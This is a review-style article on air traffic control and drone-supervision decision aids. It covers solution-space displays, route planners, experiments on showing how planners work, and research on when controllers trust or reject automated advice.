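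Treating the other aircraft as stationary and using the controlled aircraft's velocity relative to it simplifies the geometry. The other aircraft is 42.4 miles away to the north-east. A circle with a 5-mile radius around it extends 6.8 degrees to either side of the line joining the two aircraft, because the sine of that angle is 5 ÷ 42.4. If the relative velocity points inside the cone formed by these angles, the aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other.

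But a controller gives instructions in ordinary headings and speeds. The software therefore adds the other aircraft's velocity to every velocity in the cone, which moves the tip of the cone from zero to 450 knots west. The shifted cone contains all the velocities that would cause a conflict. Finally, the software discards speeds that the controlled aircraft can't fly. If its range is 410 to 480 knots, only a thin ring of the diagram remains, and the part of the ring inside the cone turns red. With more traffic, the software repeats the calculation for each aircraft, and the parts of the ring that stay clear are safe.

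In this case, the red area at 450 knots covers every heading within 13.5 degrees of north. Changing speed alone can't solve the problem, because the aircraft would have to fly slower than 355 knots or faster than 571. But changing speed affects how far it has to turn. At 410 knots, it must turn at least 9 degrees right to pass behind the other aircraft, or 21 degrees left to pass in front.

*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) gives the standard formula for how close two aircraft will come if both hold their course. Here, that distance is 42.4 miles times the sine of the angle between the relative velocity and the line joining the aircraft.

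| Instruction | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| None | 0 miles |
| Slow to 410 knots | 2.0 miles |
| Turn 10° right | 3.7 miles |
| Turn 10° right and slow to 410 knots | 5.3 miles |
| Turn 14° right | 5.2 miles |
| Turn 20° right | 7.4 miles |

The last three instructions are all in the clear part of the diagram. The controller can choose among them based on information the software doesn't have, such as a pilot's request or a plan for the next aircraft.

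### Other ways to draw the same conflict

The solution-space diagram shows which turn is safe now, but not when the aircraft can turn back or how late it will be. Two other kinds of display show the conflict on the map instead.

| Display | What it marks | What it shows in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution-space diagram | Headings and speeds that lead to a conflict | Red within 13.5° of north at 450 knots |
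| Conflict zones | Places along a route where aircraft would be too close | Red from about 26 to 34 miles ahead |
| Map of safe waypoints | Places where one extra waypoint would avoid the conflict | Halfway along the route, a safe strip 8 to 11 miles to either side |

The best-known display of conflict zones is the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, which the European research consortium PHARE developed in the 1990s. Klomp and colleagues report that PHARE first planned to give controllers highly automated solutions but dropped the idea early on because controllers opposed it. The display it built instead let controllers change a route, altitude or speed and see the zones move. However, the zones did not always match controllers' view of how serious a conflict was, and they were sometimes inconsistent with the separate conflict-detection software, which made controllers distrust them.

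The map of safe waypoints, which its designers call the Travel Space Representation, also accounts for the schedule. Suppose the aircraft in the example must leave the sector at a point 60 miles to the north in eight minutes. At its top speed of 480 knots it can fly 64 miles in that time, so a detour can add at most 4 miles. The waypoints that add exactly 4 miles form an ellipse around the route, extending 11 miles to either side at its widest. Waypoints outside the ellipse would make the aircraft late. Inside it, waypoints halfway along the route and less than about 8 miles to the side would bring the aircraft too close to the other one. If the controller clicks on a point 9 miles to the east, the aircraft flies at 470 knots, passes 5.5 miles behind the other one and leaves the sector on time.

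### What people did with them

*Solution Space Decision Support for Reducing Controller Workload in Route Merging Task* (Mercado Velasco, Borst and colleagues, 2021) tested the solution-space diagram with 12 participants, who merged aircraft onto a route in light and heavier traffic. With the diagram, participants found solutions faster, gave significantly fewer commands and reported significantly less workload. They turned aircraft off course less often and told them to join the route earlier. The separation between aircraft did not change. Mercado Velasco and colleagues see the results as a reason to run a larger, more realistic experiment.

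The participants were novices, people with some experience and professional controllers. According to van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2023), in *On the Appropriate Participant Expertise for Display Evaluation Studies*, the professionals worked out their own solution and then used the diagram to confirm it. The other two groups relied on the diagram for guidance and accepted solutions with smaller margins than the professionals would have considered. This could be true even though overall separation did not change, but 12 participants are too few to say much about each group.

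Klomp (2023), in *Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control*, found that novices using the map of safe waypoints also often chose points close to the border between safe and unsafe. This is risky because a small error can make a safe choice unsafe. In the worked example, a right turn of 14 degrees leaves 5.2 miles between the aircraft, but if the other aircraft flies 10 knots slower than expected, the gap shrinks to 4.8 miles, which breaks the rule. With a turn of 20 degrees, the same error still leaves 7 miles.

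To compare such choices, Klomp developed a measure of robustness. At each point on a planned route, the software tries many small deviations in heading and speed and calculates the fraction that stay clear of other traffic and closed airspace. If 20 out of 25 do, the robustness at that point is 0.8. The measure simplifies by treating every deviation as equally likely, but it does distinguish a route that barely stays clear from one with room for error.

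Experts' solutions were more robust than novices' in the first of Klomp's three experiments. The experts mostly used the map to check a plan they had already made, and they trusted it less. Klomp suggests that this was because the map marked as safe some solutions that experts knew to avoid. For the second experiment, he added wider separation buffers to the map and marked areas that would lead to inefficient routes. Novices' solutions in that experiment were as robust as the experts' had been in the first. The comparison is between two experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that people treat the edge of the red area as the designer's opinion of what is safe enough, and that moving the edge is a simple way to make them more careful.

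Trials of related tools in Europe's SESAR research programme found larger separation margins and better situation awareness among controllers, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks*. The tools included "what-if" and "what-else" services, which check a possible instruction and its alternatives for conflicts. But the trials also introduced new planning procedures, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

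Which display is most useful depends on the task. Klomp and colleagues describe an experiment in which four active controllers, four retired ones and four other specialists tried two further versions, one for timing and one for altitude, while putting arriving aircraft in order. The timing display helped participants manage the gaps between aircraft, but the altitude display was less useful because the aircraft were already in a continuous descent, which left few altitudes to choose from. In a later experiment with aircraft in cruise, early results showed that participants relied on the altitude display and the waypoint map and ignored the timing display.

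Some participants in the later experiment gave each stream of traffic its own altitude as soon as it entered the sector. This took more instructions than necessary but reduced their mental workload. A count of instructions, one of the measures in the merging experiment, would have made them look less efficient.

Klomp and colleagues found that controllers could be intimidated by the displays at first and needed a lot of training before they appreciated them. Professionals who commented on Bakker and colleagues' display for merging traffic near Schiphol liked it but worried about clutter. However, Borst, Visser and colleagues, in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, propose using the diagram to teach conflict detection and resolution, in response to fears that more intelligent support will erode controllers' skills.

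### Into service at Maastricht

In March 2024, the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, a EUROCONTROL centre that handles up to 5,500 flights a day, gave its controllers a constraint display called the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD). Zou and colleagues say that LORD is based on the same velocity geometry as the solution-space diagram. According to TU Delft (2024), whose researchers developed the underlying concept, the centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts but left controllers to find solutions. LORD shows controllers which actions are safe and unsafe, and lets them adjust the display to their preferences.

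The centre's engineers built the system after getting the idea through a former Delft student. TU Delft says that it lets controllers make faster and more intuitive decisions. The title of a 2024 article in EUROCONTROL's magazine *Skyway* similarly says that LORD adds "speed and flexibility" to controllers' decisions. Both organisations have an interest in LORD's success, and TU Delft's announcement gives no figures on how often controllers use it or whether it has changed their workload or the spacing between aircraft. Even so, LORD has progressed further than the slot marker.

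### Safe but inefficient

Zou and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the concept behind LORD, acknowledge that these displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often fail to lead people to the best solution. One reason is that a constraint display shows all permitted actions the same way. In the worked example, turns of 20 and 40 degrees to the right are both clear, and the diagram does not show that the larger turn wastes fuel.

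In Klomp's third experiment, which combined the waypoint map with a timing display, participants chose very different strategies, and efficiency varied greatly with the strategy. Klomp considers this partly a success, because the display left people free to work in their own way, but he also concludes that it does not replace expertise.

The other reason is that designers simplify the displays to keep them readable. The waypoint map lets the controller add only one waypoint at a time. One waypoint is enough to get around one aircraft, but when several are in the way, the best route may need two or three turns. A controller who picks the best-looking single waypoint each time can end up with a poor route overall.

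### A planner that searches the same picture

Zou and colleagues let software do the searching, but base the search on the picture that the controller already sees. Their planner starts at the aircraft's position and finds the points on a grid that the aircraft could fly to next in a straight line. It rejects any point that is less than 10 miles away or that would require a turn of more than 60 degrees, delay the aircraft by more than five minutes, or take it through closed airspace or too close to other traffic. The remaining points are the solution space for the next waypoint.

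The planner then uses A*, a standard search method, to decide which point to explore first. For each point, it adds the flying time so far to the time a direct flight from there to the exit would take, and picks the point with the lowest total. In the worked example, going through the waypoint 9 miles to the east adds 2.6 miles to the route, or 21 seconds at a constant 450 knots. The planner works out a new solution space from the chosen point and continues until it reaches the exit.

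Most of the planner's speed comes from how it checks for conflicts. It draws conflict zones like PHARE's and treats them as walls, rather than calculating the closest approach for every possible leg of the route. It then applies shadowcasting, a technique from computer games for working out which squares a character can see. Any point in the shadow of a zone is out of reach, so the planner doesn't have to check it separately.

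Zou and colleagues tested the planner on simulated traffic in a sector above the Netherlands, with 2 to 20 aircraft at one altitude and 100 random scenarios for each number of aircraft. It planned routes for one aircraft at a time, and each route had to avoid those already chosen. With a 5-mile grid and up to five extra waypoints, the faster version of the planner took an average of 3.69 milliseconds per path when it used conflict zones and 12.53 milliseconds when it calculated every closest approach. It found a safe path for 98.5% of aircraft using conflict zones and 99.7% using closest approaches. People take at least 100 milliseconds to respond to something on a screen, so a controller could try successive changes and see new routes without noticeable delay.

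When the researchers limited the planner to one extra waypoint, as on the waypoint map, it failed much more often in heavy traffic. This supports their explanation of why people get stuck with that display.

The planner has a weakness of its own, which is that a search for the shortest delay tends to produce routes close to the 5-mile minimum. It therefore favours the same tight solutions as Klomp's novices. Zou and colleagues offer a version that balances delay against separation, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

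cost = *w* × (delay ÷ maximum delay) + (1 − *w*) × (minimum separation ÷ actual separation)

Suppose one route adds 30 seconds of delay and passes 5.5 miles from the nearest aircraft, while another adds 60 seconds and passes 8 miles away. With a maximum delay of 300 seconds and *w* at 0.5, their costs are 0.50 and 0.41, so the planner takes the second route. With *w* at 0.9, the costs are 0.18 and 0.24, so it takes the first. Zou and colleagues want controllers to be able to set *w*. So far this version works only with the slower method of checking for conflicts, and the wider spacing brought much less benefit in crowded scenarios.

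The tests also left out much of what makes real traffic difficult. Each aircraft flew at a constant speed and turned instantly, and the planner knew every other aircraft's route exactly. Zou and colleagues suggest handling uncertainty as controllers do, by adding a buffer to the 5 miles.

A path from this planner is a directive advisory, but the controller can compare it with a display of the alternatives. If the path bends east, a red zone on the map shows what it is avoiding. The limits on turns and waypoints also make the path look more like one a controller would choose, which may make controllers more likely to accept it. But Zou and colleagues did not test with users whether any of this makes the planner easier to understand. The closest evidence is an experiment in Berning's (2021) *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, where ten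 people understood a different planner's decisions better when the waypoint map also showed its constraints. Zou and colleagues' planner may be harder to follow, because a path with five extra waypoints has a different solution space at each one. A display that is clear for a single turn could become confusing when the controller has to check six legs.

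## Does showing how the planner works help people understand it?

Showing how the planner works helps somewhat. In the most direct experiment, people who saw more of a route planner's search answered more questions about it correctly. But they still got more than a third of the questions wrong at the end, and their confidence rose whether or not they were right. Operators supervising drones in real time mostly ignored the search until the planner failed. Explanations that answer a specific question, such as why a route goes north instead of south, are shorter, but so far there is little evidence that they improve understanding.

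### One route, three things to understand

Suppose a drone has to deliver medicine to a hospital 10 km to the east. Two thin no-fly zones run north to south across the direct route. The western zone is 4 km from the start and extends 3 km north of that route and 2 km south of it. The eastern zone is 7 km from the start and extends 1 km north and 5 km south. The planner sends the drone north, but the supervisor expected it to go south, where the end of the western zone is closer.

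| What the supervisor may ask | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the plan? | Fly round the northern end of the western zone, then straight to the hospital, 11.7 km in all |
| Why north and not south? | The eastern zone blocks the direct way from the southern end, and a detour round it makes the southern route 11.9 km |
| How did the planner find the route? | It checked the southern end first, because a straight flight from there would make the route only 10.8 km. It then found the eastern zone in the way, raised its estimate to 11.9 km and went back to the northern end |

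Each answer helps the supervisor catch a different problem. A supervisor who knows the plan can check that it keeps the drone away from other aircraft. Knowing the reason for the plan makes it possible to catch a bad input. If the eastern zone reopened an hour ago, for example, the southern route is now almost a kilometre shorter. Knowing how the planner searches mainly helps the supervisor predict its failures. A planner that only considers points on a 1 km grid can miss a gap 500 metres wide, and a supervisor who knows this can look for the gap.

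Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, distinguishes operational transparency from engineering transparency. Operational transparency means showing what the automation is doing, what its goals are and how it affects its surroundings, and engineering transparency means showing its inner workings. The drone's route is operational information, and the order in which the planner checked the two ends of the zone is engineering information. The reason for going north doesn't fit neatly into either category because it depends on the no-fly zones, and Zou puts such constraints in a separate category, domain transparency.

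### Drawing the search

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, tested how much people could learn about a planner's method from pictures alone. They designed six levels of disclosure, each adding to the one before. In the drone example, Level 4 would show a branch running to the southern end of the western zone and on towards the eastern one. Level 5 would show the planner growing that branch before it tried the north.

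The participants were 40 staff and students at Delft University of Technology who had a general idea of route planning but no detailed knowledge of the algorithms. Half studied Theta*, which searches a grid and straightens its routes as it goes. The others studied Informed RRT*, which scatters random points, connects them into a tree and keeps improving its best route. Participants could add and remove obstacles and see how the route changed. At each level they answered the same eight questions, such as whether the algorithm always finds the shortest path, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

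| Level | What it adds | Theta*: correct | Theta*: confidence | Informed RRT*: correct | Informed RRT*: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The final route | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 1 | The area that the search can cover | 32% | 59 | 47% | 57 |
| 2 | The grid or random points | 42% | 63 | 53% | 62 |
| 3 | The points explored, with the cost of a route through each | 44% | 66 | 57% | 65 |
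| 4 | The search tree, which shows all the partial routes | 49% | 70 | 61% | 70 |
| 5 | A replay of the search, step by step | 54% | 75 | 63% | 73 |

Zou and Borst dropped Level 0 because people in the trial runs struggled to finish on time. From Level 1 to Level 5, the average score rose from 2.6 correct answers to 4.3 for Theta* and from 3.8 to 5.0 for Informed RRT*. Random guessing would give about 2.5, so the Theta* group started close to chance. No gain from one level to the next was statistically significant. Scores for Theta* were significantly higher than at Level 1 once people saw the search tree, but scores for Informed RRT* were significantly higher only once they saw the replay.

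Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Everyone saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times, with more time to experiment at each level. Zou and Borst kept the order fixed because the higher levels contain everything in the lower ones, so starting at a higher level would have given the answers away. A comparison group that stayed at Level 1 for all five rounds would have shown how much people learn from practice alone.

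Participants' confidence rose more consistently than their accuracy. By Level 5, those studying Theta* rated their confidence at 75 out of 100 on average but got only 54% of answers right. People were generally more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so confidence was still some guide to accuracy. But it also rose for wrong answers, which is a problem if a supervisor relies on confidence to decide when to check a plan.

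The questions also tested knowledge of the algorithm rather than the ability to tell a good route from a bad one. A supervisor could know how Theta* searches and still not notice that someone had entered the wrong no-fly zone.

### When seeing more caused confusion

The display was one source of confusion because Theta* explores points, but the display coloured the whole grid cell around each one. The coloured cells made it look plausible that each point represents a visible region, which was a wrong answer to one of the questions. At Levels 4 and 5, some participants changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

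Participants also became confused when the algorithm did something they didn't expect. Some had assumed that Theta* searched around the corners of obstacles, and the grid that appeared at Level 2 didn't fit this idea. The grid didn't match the route either, because Theta* can cut across grid lines. Theta* always continues from the point with the lowest estimated total cost, but other participants saw the replay jump from place to place and concluded that it explores at random. The search in the drone example also jumps from south to north, and the reason is clear only to someone who can see that 11.9 km is more than 11.7 km. Zou and Borst suggest stating the rule in words so that people don't have to infer it from the picture.

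The researchers had expected Informed RRT* to be harder to understand because it is random, but participants scored significantly higher on it. They argue that the scattered points made its strategy obvious. This is probably only part of the reason, because the gap between the groups was widest at Level 1, before the display showed any points. The correct answers differed between the two algorithms, and those for Informed RRT* may have been easier to guess.

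Full disclosure can also be slow. On one set of game maps, extracting the search tree at every step took about 30 times as long as the A* search itself. Zou and Borst recommend recording only the essential data during the search and drawing the tree afterwards. They consider Level 4 a good compromise between speed, clutter and understanding.

### Supervising drones under time pressure

Zou's dissertation also tests what information people look at while managing traffic. Sixteen drone experts and researchers supervised simulated deliveries near Rotterdam airport in eight five-minute runs each. They had to keep 8 or 16 drones at least 1 km from crewed aircraft without delaying the deliveries too much. A planner rerouted the drones automatically, but in half the runs it failed to find a route for one of them. Participants could turn eight kinds of information on and off.

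Participants relied most on the predicted closest approach, a cross on the route that marked where the drone would come nearest to a crewed aircraft. Many turned it on at the start and left it on, so display time alone may overstate how much they used it. But they clicked on it for details far more often than on the equivalent cross for a direct flight to the destination.

Participants looked at the picture of the planner's search mainly when the planner failed. In normal runs, the median display time was close to zero. They replayed the search step by step in only 8 of the 128 runs, and rarely did so even after a failure. Some were puzzled when the planner failed but understood why as soon as they noticed a new aircraft crossing the drone's path. For them, the change in traffic explained the failure better than the details of the search did.

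The picture of the explored area also helped participants decide what to do next. If most of the branches that got past an aircraft's path were on the right, it made sense to try that side. Ten of the 16 participants preferred Informed RRT*, partly because its tree gave them such hints. Participants also reported less workload with it than with Zeta*-SIPP, the grid-based alternative, in the harder failure scenario. However, 12 participants solved the problem with Informed RRT* and 11 with Zeta*-SIPP, so the hints made little difference to the outcome.

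These results fit an earlier survey in the same dissertation, in which 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts rated possible displays. Both groups preferred operational information in normal conditions and saw more value in engineering information after a failure. One controller wanted to know the reason for a route and its disadvantages, but not how the system found it.

The experiment shows which displays people chose to look at, but not whether those displays made them better supervisors, because every participant had access to all eight. Participants may also have learned how the planners worked during their ten training runs, so a new operator might need the replay more.

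### "Why this plan and not mine?"

The controller in the survey was asking for something closer to a contrastive explanation, an account of why the system chose one option over a particular alternative. Our drone's supervisor needs only the reasons that rule out going south, not every reason for the northern route.

The software can produce the answer by planning again with the person's suggestion included. A tool described in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) does this and compares the two plans on measures such as duration and number of steps. For the drone, the software would find the best route round the southern end of the western zone and report that it is 0.2 km longer.

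Another method, which Zou and Borst describe in their review of earlier work, finds the smallest change to the map that would make the person's route the best one. If the northern end of the eastern zone were 200 metres further south, the southern route would be slightly shorter. From this, the supervisor can see that the decision was close and that exactly where the zone ends is worth checking.

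A contrastive explanation, which says why an agent did one thing rather than another, can be much shorter than a full one. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from an office kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one.

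Winikoff tested such explanations on people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 participants, who received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Contrastive explanations led to higher ratings of people's own understanding than full ones in only one of six scenarios. Six tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one such result even if the type of explanation makes no difference. The study didn't test whether people actually understood the systems better.

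Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full version, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive version explained why it hadn't tossed the pancake instead. It didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. Winikoff therefore suggests letting users name the alternative themselves.

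Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested explanations on a task with a measurable result. Their 131 participants planned a family's afternoon, choosing among 19 goals that could not all fit. When someone asked why the plan left out a goal, the software looked for the smallest sets of goals that could not be achieved together. In a simple case, if cooking dinner and taking the children to a match both need the evening, the answer to "why not cook?" is that cooking conflicts with the match.

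Half the participants chose from a fixed list of questions and got standard answers. The others could ask in their own words, and a language model translated between them and the planning software. The conversational version got better ratings for helpfulness, but the average scores were almost the same, at 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27. Both groups received explanations, so this comparison can't show whether explanations help at all. Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations of this kind worked better than none.

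The planning software computed the conflicts, so the answers did not depend on a language model's account of its own reasoning. The language model could still misread a question or summarise an answer badly. In a sample of 100 questions, it correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. The researchers did not measure whether its summaries were accurate.

### Correcting the supervisor's map

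A plan can look wrong to a person whose model of the situation differs from the planner's. Model reconciliation explains the plan by pointing out those differences.

Suppose the drone's supervisor doesn't know about the eastern zone. On the supervisor's mental map, the southern route is 10.8 km and clearly the best. The supervisor also thinks the drone can fly 25 km on one charge, when it can fly only 20. The system looks for the fewest corrections that would make its own route the best on the supervisor's map too. Telling the supervisor that there is a no-fly zone 7 km from the start is enough. The system leaves out the battery correction because both routes are well within range.

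This also lets the supervisor correct the system, for example by pointing out that the zone has reopened. But model reconciliation doesn't help a supervisor who knows about both zones but has misjudged the distances. The supervisor's map already matches the system's, so the system has to compare the lengths of the two routes instead.

The main difficulty is finding out what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) notes that many earlier methods assume the robot already knows this, which is unrealistic when people would have to describe everything they believe. It proposes using a language model to predict, from the person's question, how their beliefs differ from the robot's model. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation may be useless. Zou and Borst raise this objection and prefer to disclose how the algorithm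 works so that people can correct their own ideas. Their experiment shows, however, that people can misread the disclosure too. The experiments by Winikoff and by Fouilhé and colleagues don't resolve this disagreement, because neither tested explanations based on an estimate of what the person believed.

### An interface with two modes

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, January 2026) proposes separating what controllers see during live traffic from what they can study afterwards. It describes Agent Mallard, software that plans instructions for all the aircraft in a sector. When Mallard predicts a conflict, it works through a ranked list of standard solutions, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or having one descend. It simulates the effect of each on the rest of the traffic and accepts the first complete plan that is safe.

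In live use, the controller would see the intended trajectories, marked with the points where the software plans to issue instructions. The screen would also show instructions ready for approval and any conflicts, along with suggested solutions. For training and review, a second mode would show the full reasoning. Controllers could replay each conflict and see how the software classified it, which solution it chose and how the plan changed. They could also inspect the condition that triggers each instruction, such as two aircraft having passed each other. During live work, these details would be available only on request.

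Mallard's reasoning may be easier for controllers to follow than a search tree because it uses manoeuvres they already know. In walkthroughs, UK controllers and instructors said its logic broadly matched their own, but the walkthroughs did not test the displays. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both modes and leave testing their effect on controllers to future work. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, plan to assess Mallard with exercises from a course for trainee controllers once it is mature, but their method grades how well the software controls traffic rather than whether people understand it.

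Zou's drone experiment supports keeping the live display simple, but it also suggests that the most important case to test is when the planner fails. If Mallard can't find a safe plan, it moves the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts the controller. The controller is then most likely to want to know what the software has already tried, but may have the least time to look it up.

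## What makes supervisors trust or reject a planner's solution?

Air traffic controllers accept a planner's solution more readily when it matches how they would have solved the problem themselves. But in the main experiment on this, they rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions when they believed software had produced them. Explaining a recommendation usually helps people use it well, at least in laboratory tasks with unmanned vehicles, and mostly without adding to their workload. Explanations don't always lead people to accept more advice, and they shouldn't, because some of the advice is wrong.

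### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour, such as issuing the speed that the software advised. They argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the automation completely.

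A controller may trust an advisory but ignore it because the pilot has asked for something else, or doubt it but follow it because there is no time to check. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports only a modest correlation between people's trust in an aid and how often they followed it, in line with earlier research. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

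Reliance is well calibrated if people rely on a system more where it is more often right. The overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether they do. If 80 of a planner's 100 solutions are right, two supervisors can each accept 80 solutions but differ in how many wrong ones they accept.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
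| Supervisor A | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Supervisor B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 32 |

Supervisor A accepts 95% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. Supervisor B accepts 80% of both, so B's decisions don't depend on whether a solution is right, and B would make fewer mistakes by accepting everything.

Researchers often measure this difference as sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

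Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Supervisor A's sensitivity is about 2.5 and B's is zero. To calculate sensitivity, a researcher has to know which advice was wrong, so a researcher can't tell much about the calibration of NASA's controllers from the finding that they changed most of the speed advisories they saw.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

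Strategic conformance is how closely the way a machine appears to solve a problem matches the person's own way. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst wanted to know whether controllers would accept advice from software that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such software existed, so they recorded controllers' solutions and played them back, presenting them as the software's. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment.

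Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, first resolved conflicts by hand using a solution-space diagram. Each scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, along with other traffic. The researchers made four versions of each of the four basic scenarios by rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points, so that controllers wouldn't recognise them.

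About two weeks later, the same controllers worked the scenarios again with advice they believed was automated. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. Half of the 512 advisories repeated the controller's own solution. The other half were a colleague's solutions, which also resolved the conflict safely but moved a different aircraft or used a different manoeuvre. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

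| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The difference in acceptance was statistically significant, but traffic mattered just as much. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. Every advisory in this experiment worked, so that did no harm, but it also means the results can't show whether a matching solution improves calibration.

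Surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that repeated their own solutions (61 according to TU Delft's project page). They may have done so partly because the researchers had told them that each advisory would resolve the conflict but might not be the best way to do it, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

### Why would controllers reject their own solutions?

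Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied 14 Swedish controllers to test three possible reasons for rejecting automated advice. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might be biased against automation, or the display might not make the advice clear enough.

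Inconsistency looks like the best explanation. Each controller solved the same conflict, between two aircraft crossing at right angles, four times. Eleven of the 14 each kept to one general rule. Seven always steered one aircraft behind the other, and four always steered one in front. But only three turned the same aircraft to the right all four times. A controller whose rule is to go behind may move a different aircraft each time, so an exact replay can look like somebody else's solution. Software that imitates a controller would have to learn the rule, and controllers often find it hard to say what their rule is.

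Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to another controller or to automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so the test could not show whether the label biased their decisions. Two said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. On a questionnaire, controllers rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

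Nine trainees compared two versions of the solution-space diagram. They said the more detailed version made it easier to see the reason for a solution, but they accepted the same share of advisories with both. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. This difference is in the same direction as the one at Shannon, but it is far from significant.

### Losing the second opinion

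Advice that matches the supervisor's habits also repeats the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a controller and a planner each choose a poor solution in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent. When the controller chooses poorly, the planner's solution is sound nine times out of ten, and the disagreement gives the controller a reason to look again. If the planner copies the controller perfectly, its solution is poor in exactly the same cases, so no disagreement alerts the controller to the mistake.

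Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. In terms of the earlier table, controllers would accept more of the right solutions but also more of the wrong ones. Personal styles could also complicate handovers, because the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing and why.

A second opinion would also waste a lot of a controller's time if they investigated every disagreement. There are usually several good ways to resolve a conflict, so most disagreements don't reveal an error. The Shannon controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, all of which were safe.

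Westin and colleagues suggest a hypothetical compromise for introducing new software. The software would imitate the controller closely at first, then gradually move towards better solutions once the controller trusted it. But trust built while the software agreed with the controller is weak evidence of how good its advice is when they disagree.

### Explaining a recommended plan

A designer can also explain the solution instead of changing it to suit the supervisor. Many experiments on such explanations use the three-level model of transparency in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). Level 1 covers the software's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and Level 3 adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. If the software recommends sending a particular drone to search a bay,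 Level 1 shows the drone and its route. Level 2 might show that the software put endurance ahead of speed, and Level 3 might show a prediction that the drone will arrive in 20 minutes with half its fuel left.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), people directed several unmanned vehicles with help from software that recommended a main plan and an alternative. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

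The software was wrong equally often at every level, so the rise in trust alone doesn't show better calibration. The improvement in performance is better evidence, because someone who always accepted the main plan would have been right in only five of eight missions, however much explanation the display included.

Explanations sometimes take time to use. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people used an automated classifier to identify targets. Information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty improved participants' performance but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. In another experiment, people worked with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasoning better when the display showed predicted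 outcomes along with the robot's plan and reasons, and their workload did not increase. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Later experiments simplified the task to measure the two separately. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, software advised which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, and its advice was right 75% of the time. One display gave only basic information about how the software had weighed the vehicles' capabilities, while the other also explained the software's calculations and showed projected outcomes. With the fuller display, people accepted more of the right advice and were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also made correct decisions faster and reported less workload.

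Sensitivity (d′) can rise without people catching more errors. If someone goes from accepting 80% of right advice to accepting 90%, and still accepts 40% of wrong advice, d′ rises from about 1.1 to 1.5. The person makes fewer mistakes overall but is no better at catching a bad plan. This matters for a supervisor whose main job is to stop the occasional dangerous plan, and is a good reason to report both acceptance rates.

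Stating the software's confidence did not help in this experiment. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also found no benefit from showing a valid measure of confidence with each piece of advice, although telling people beforehand about simple features of the algorithm improved performance substantially. A supervisor who is told that the software is only "somewhat confident" may be more careful, but still isn't told what to check.

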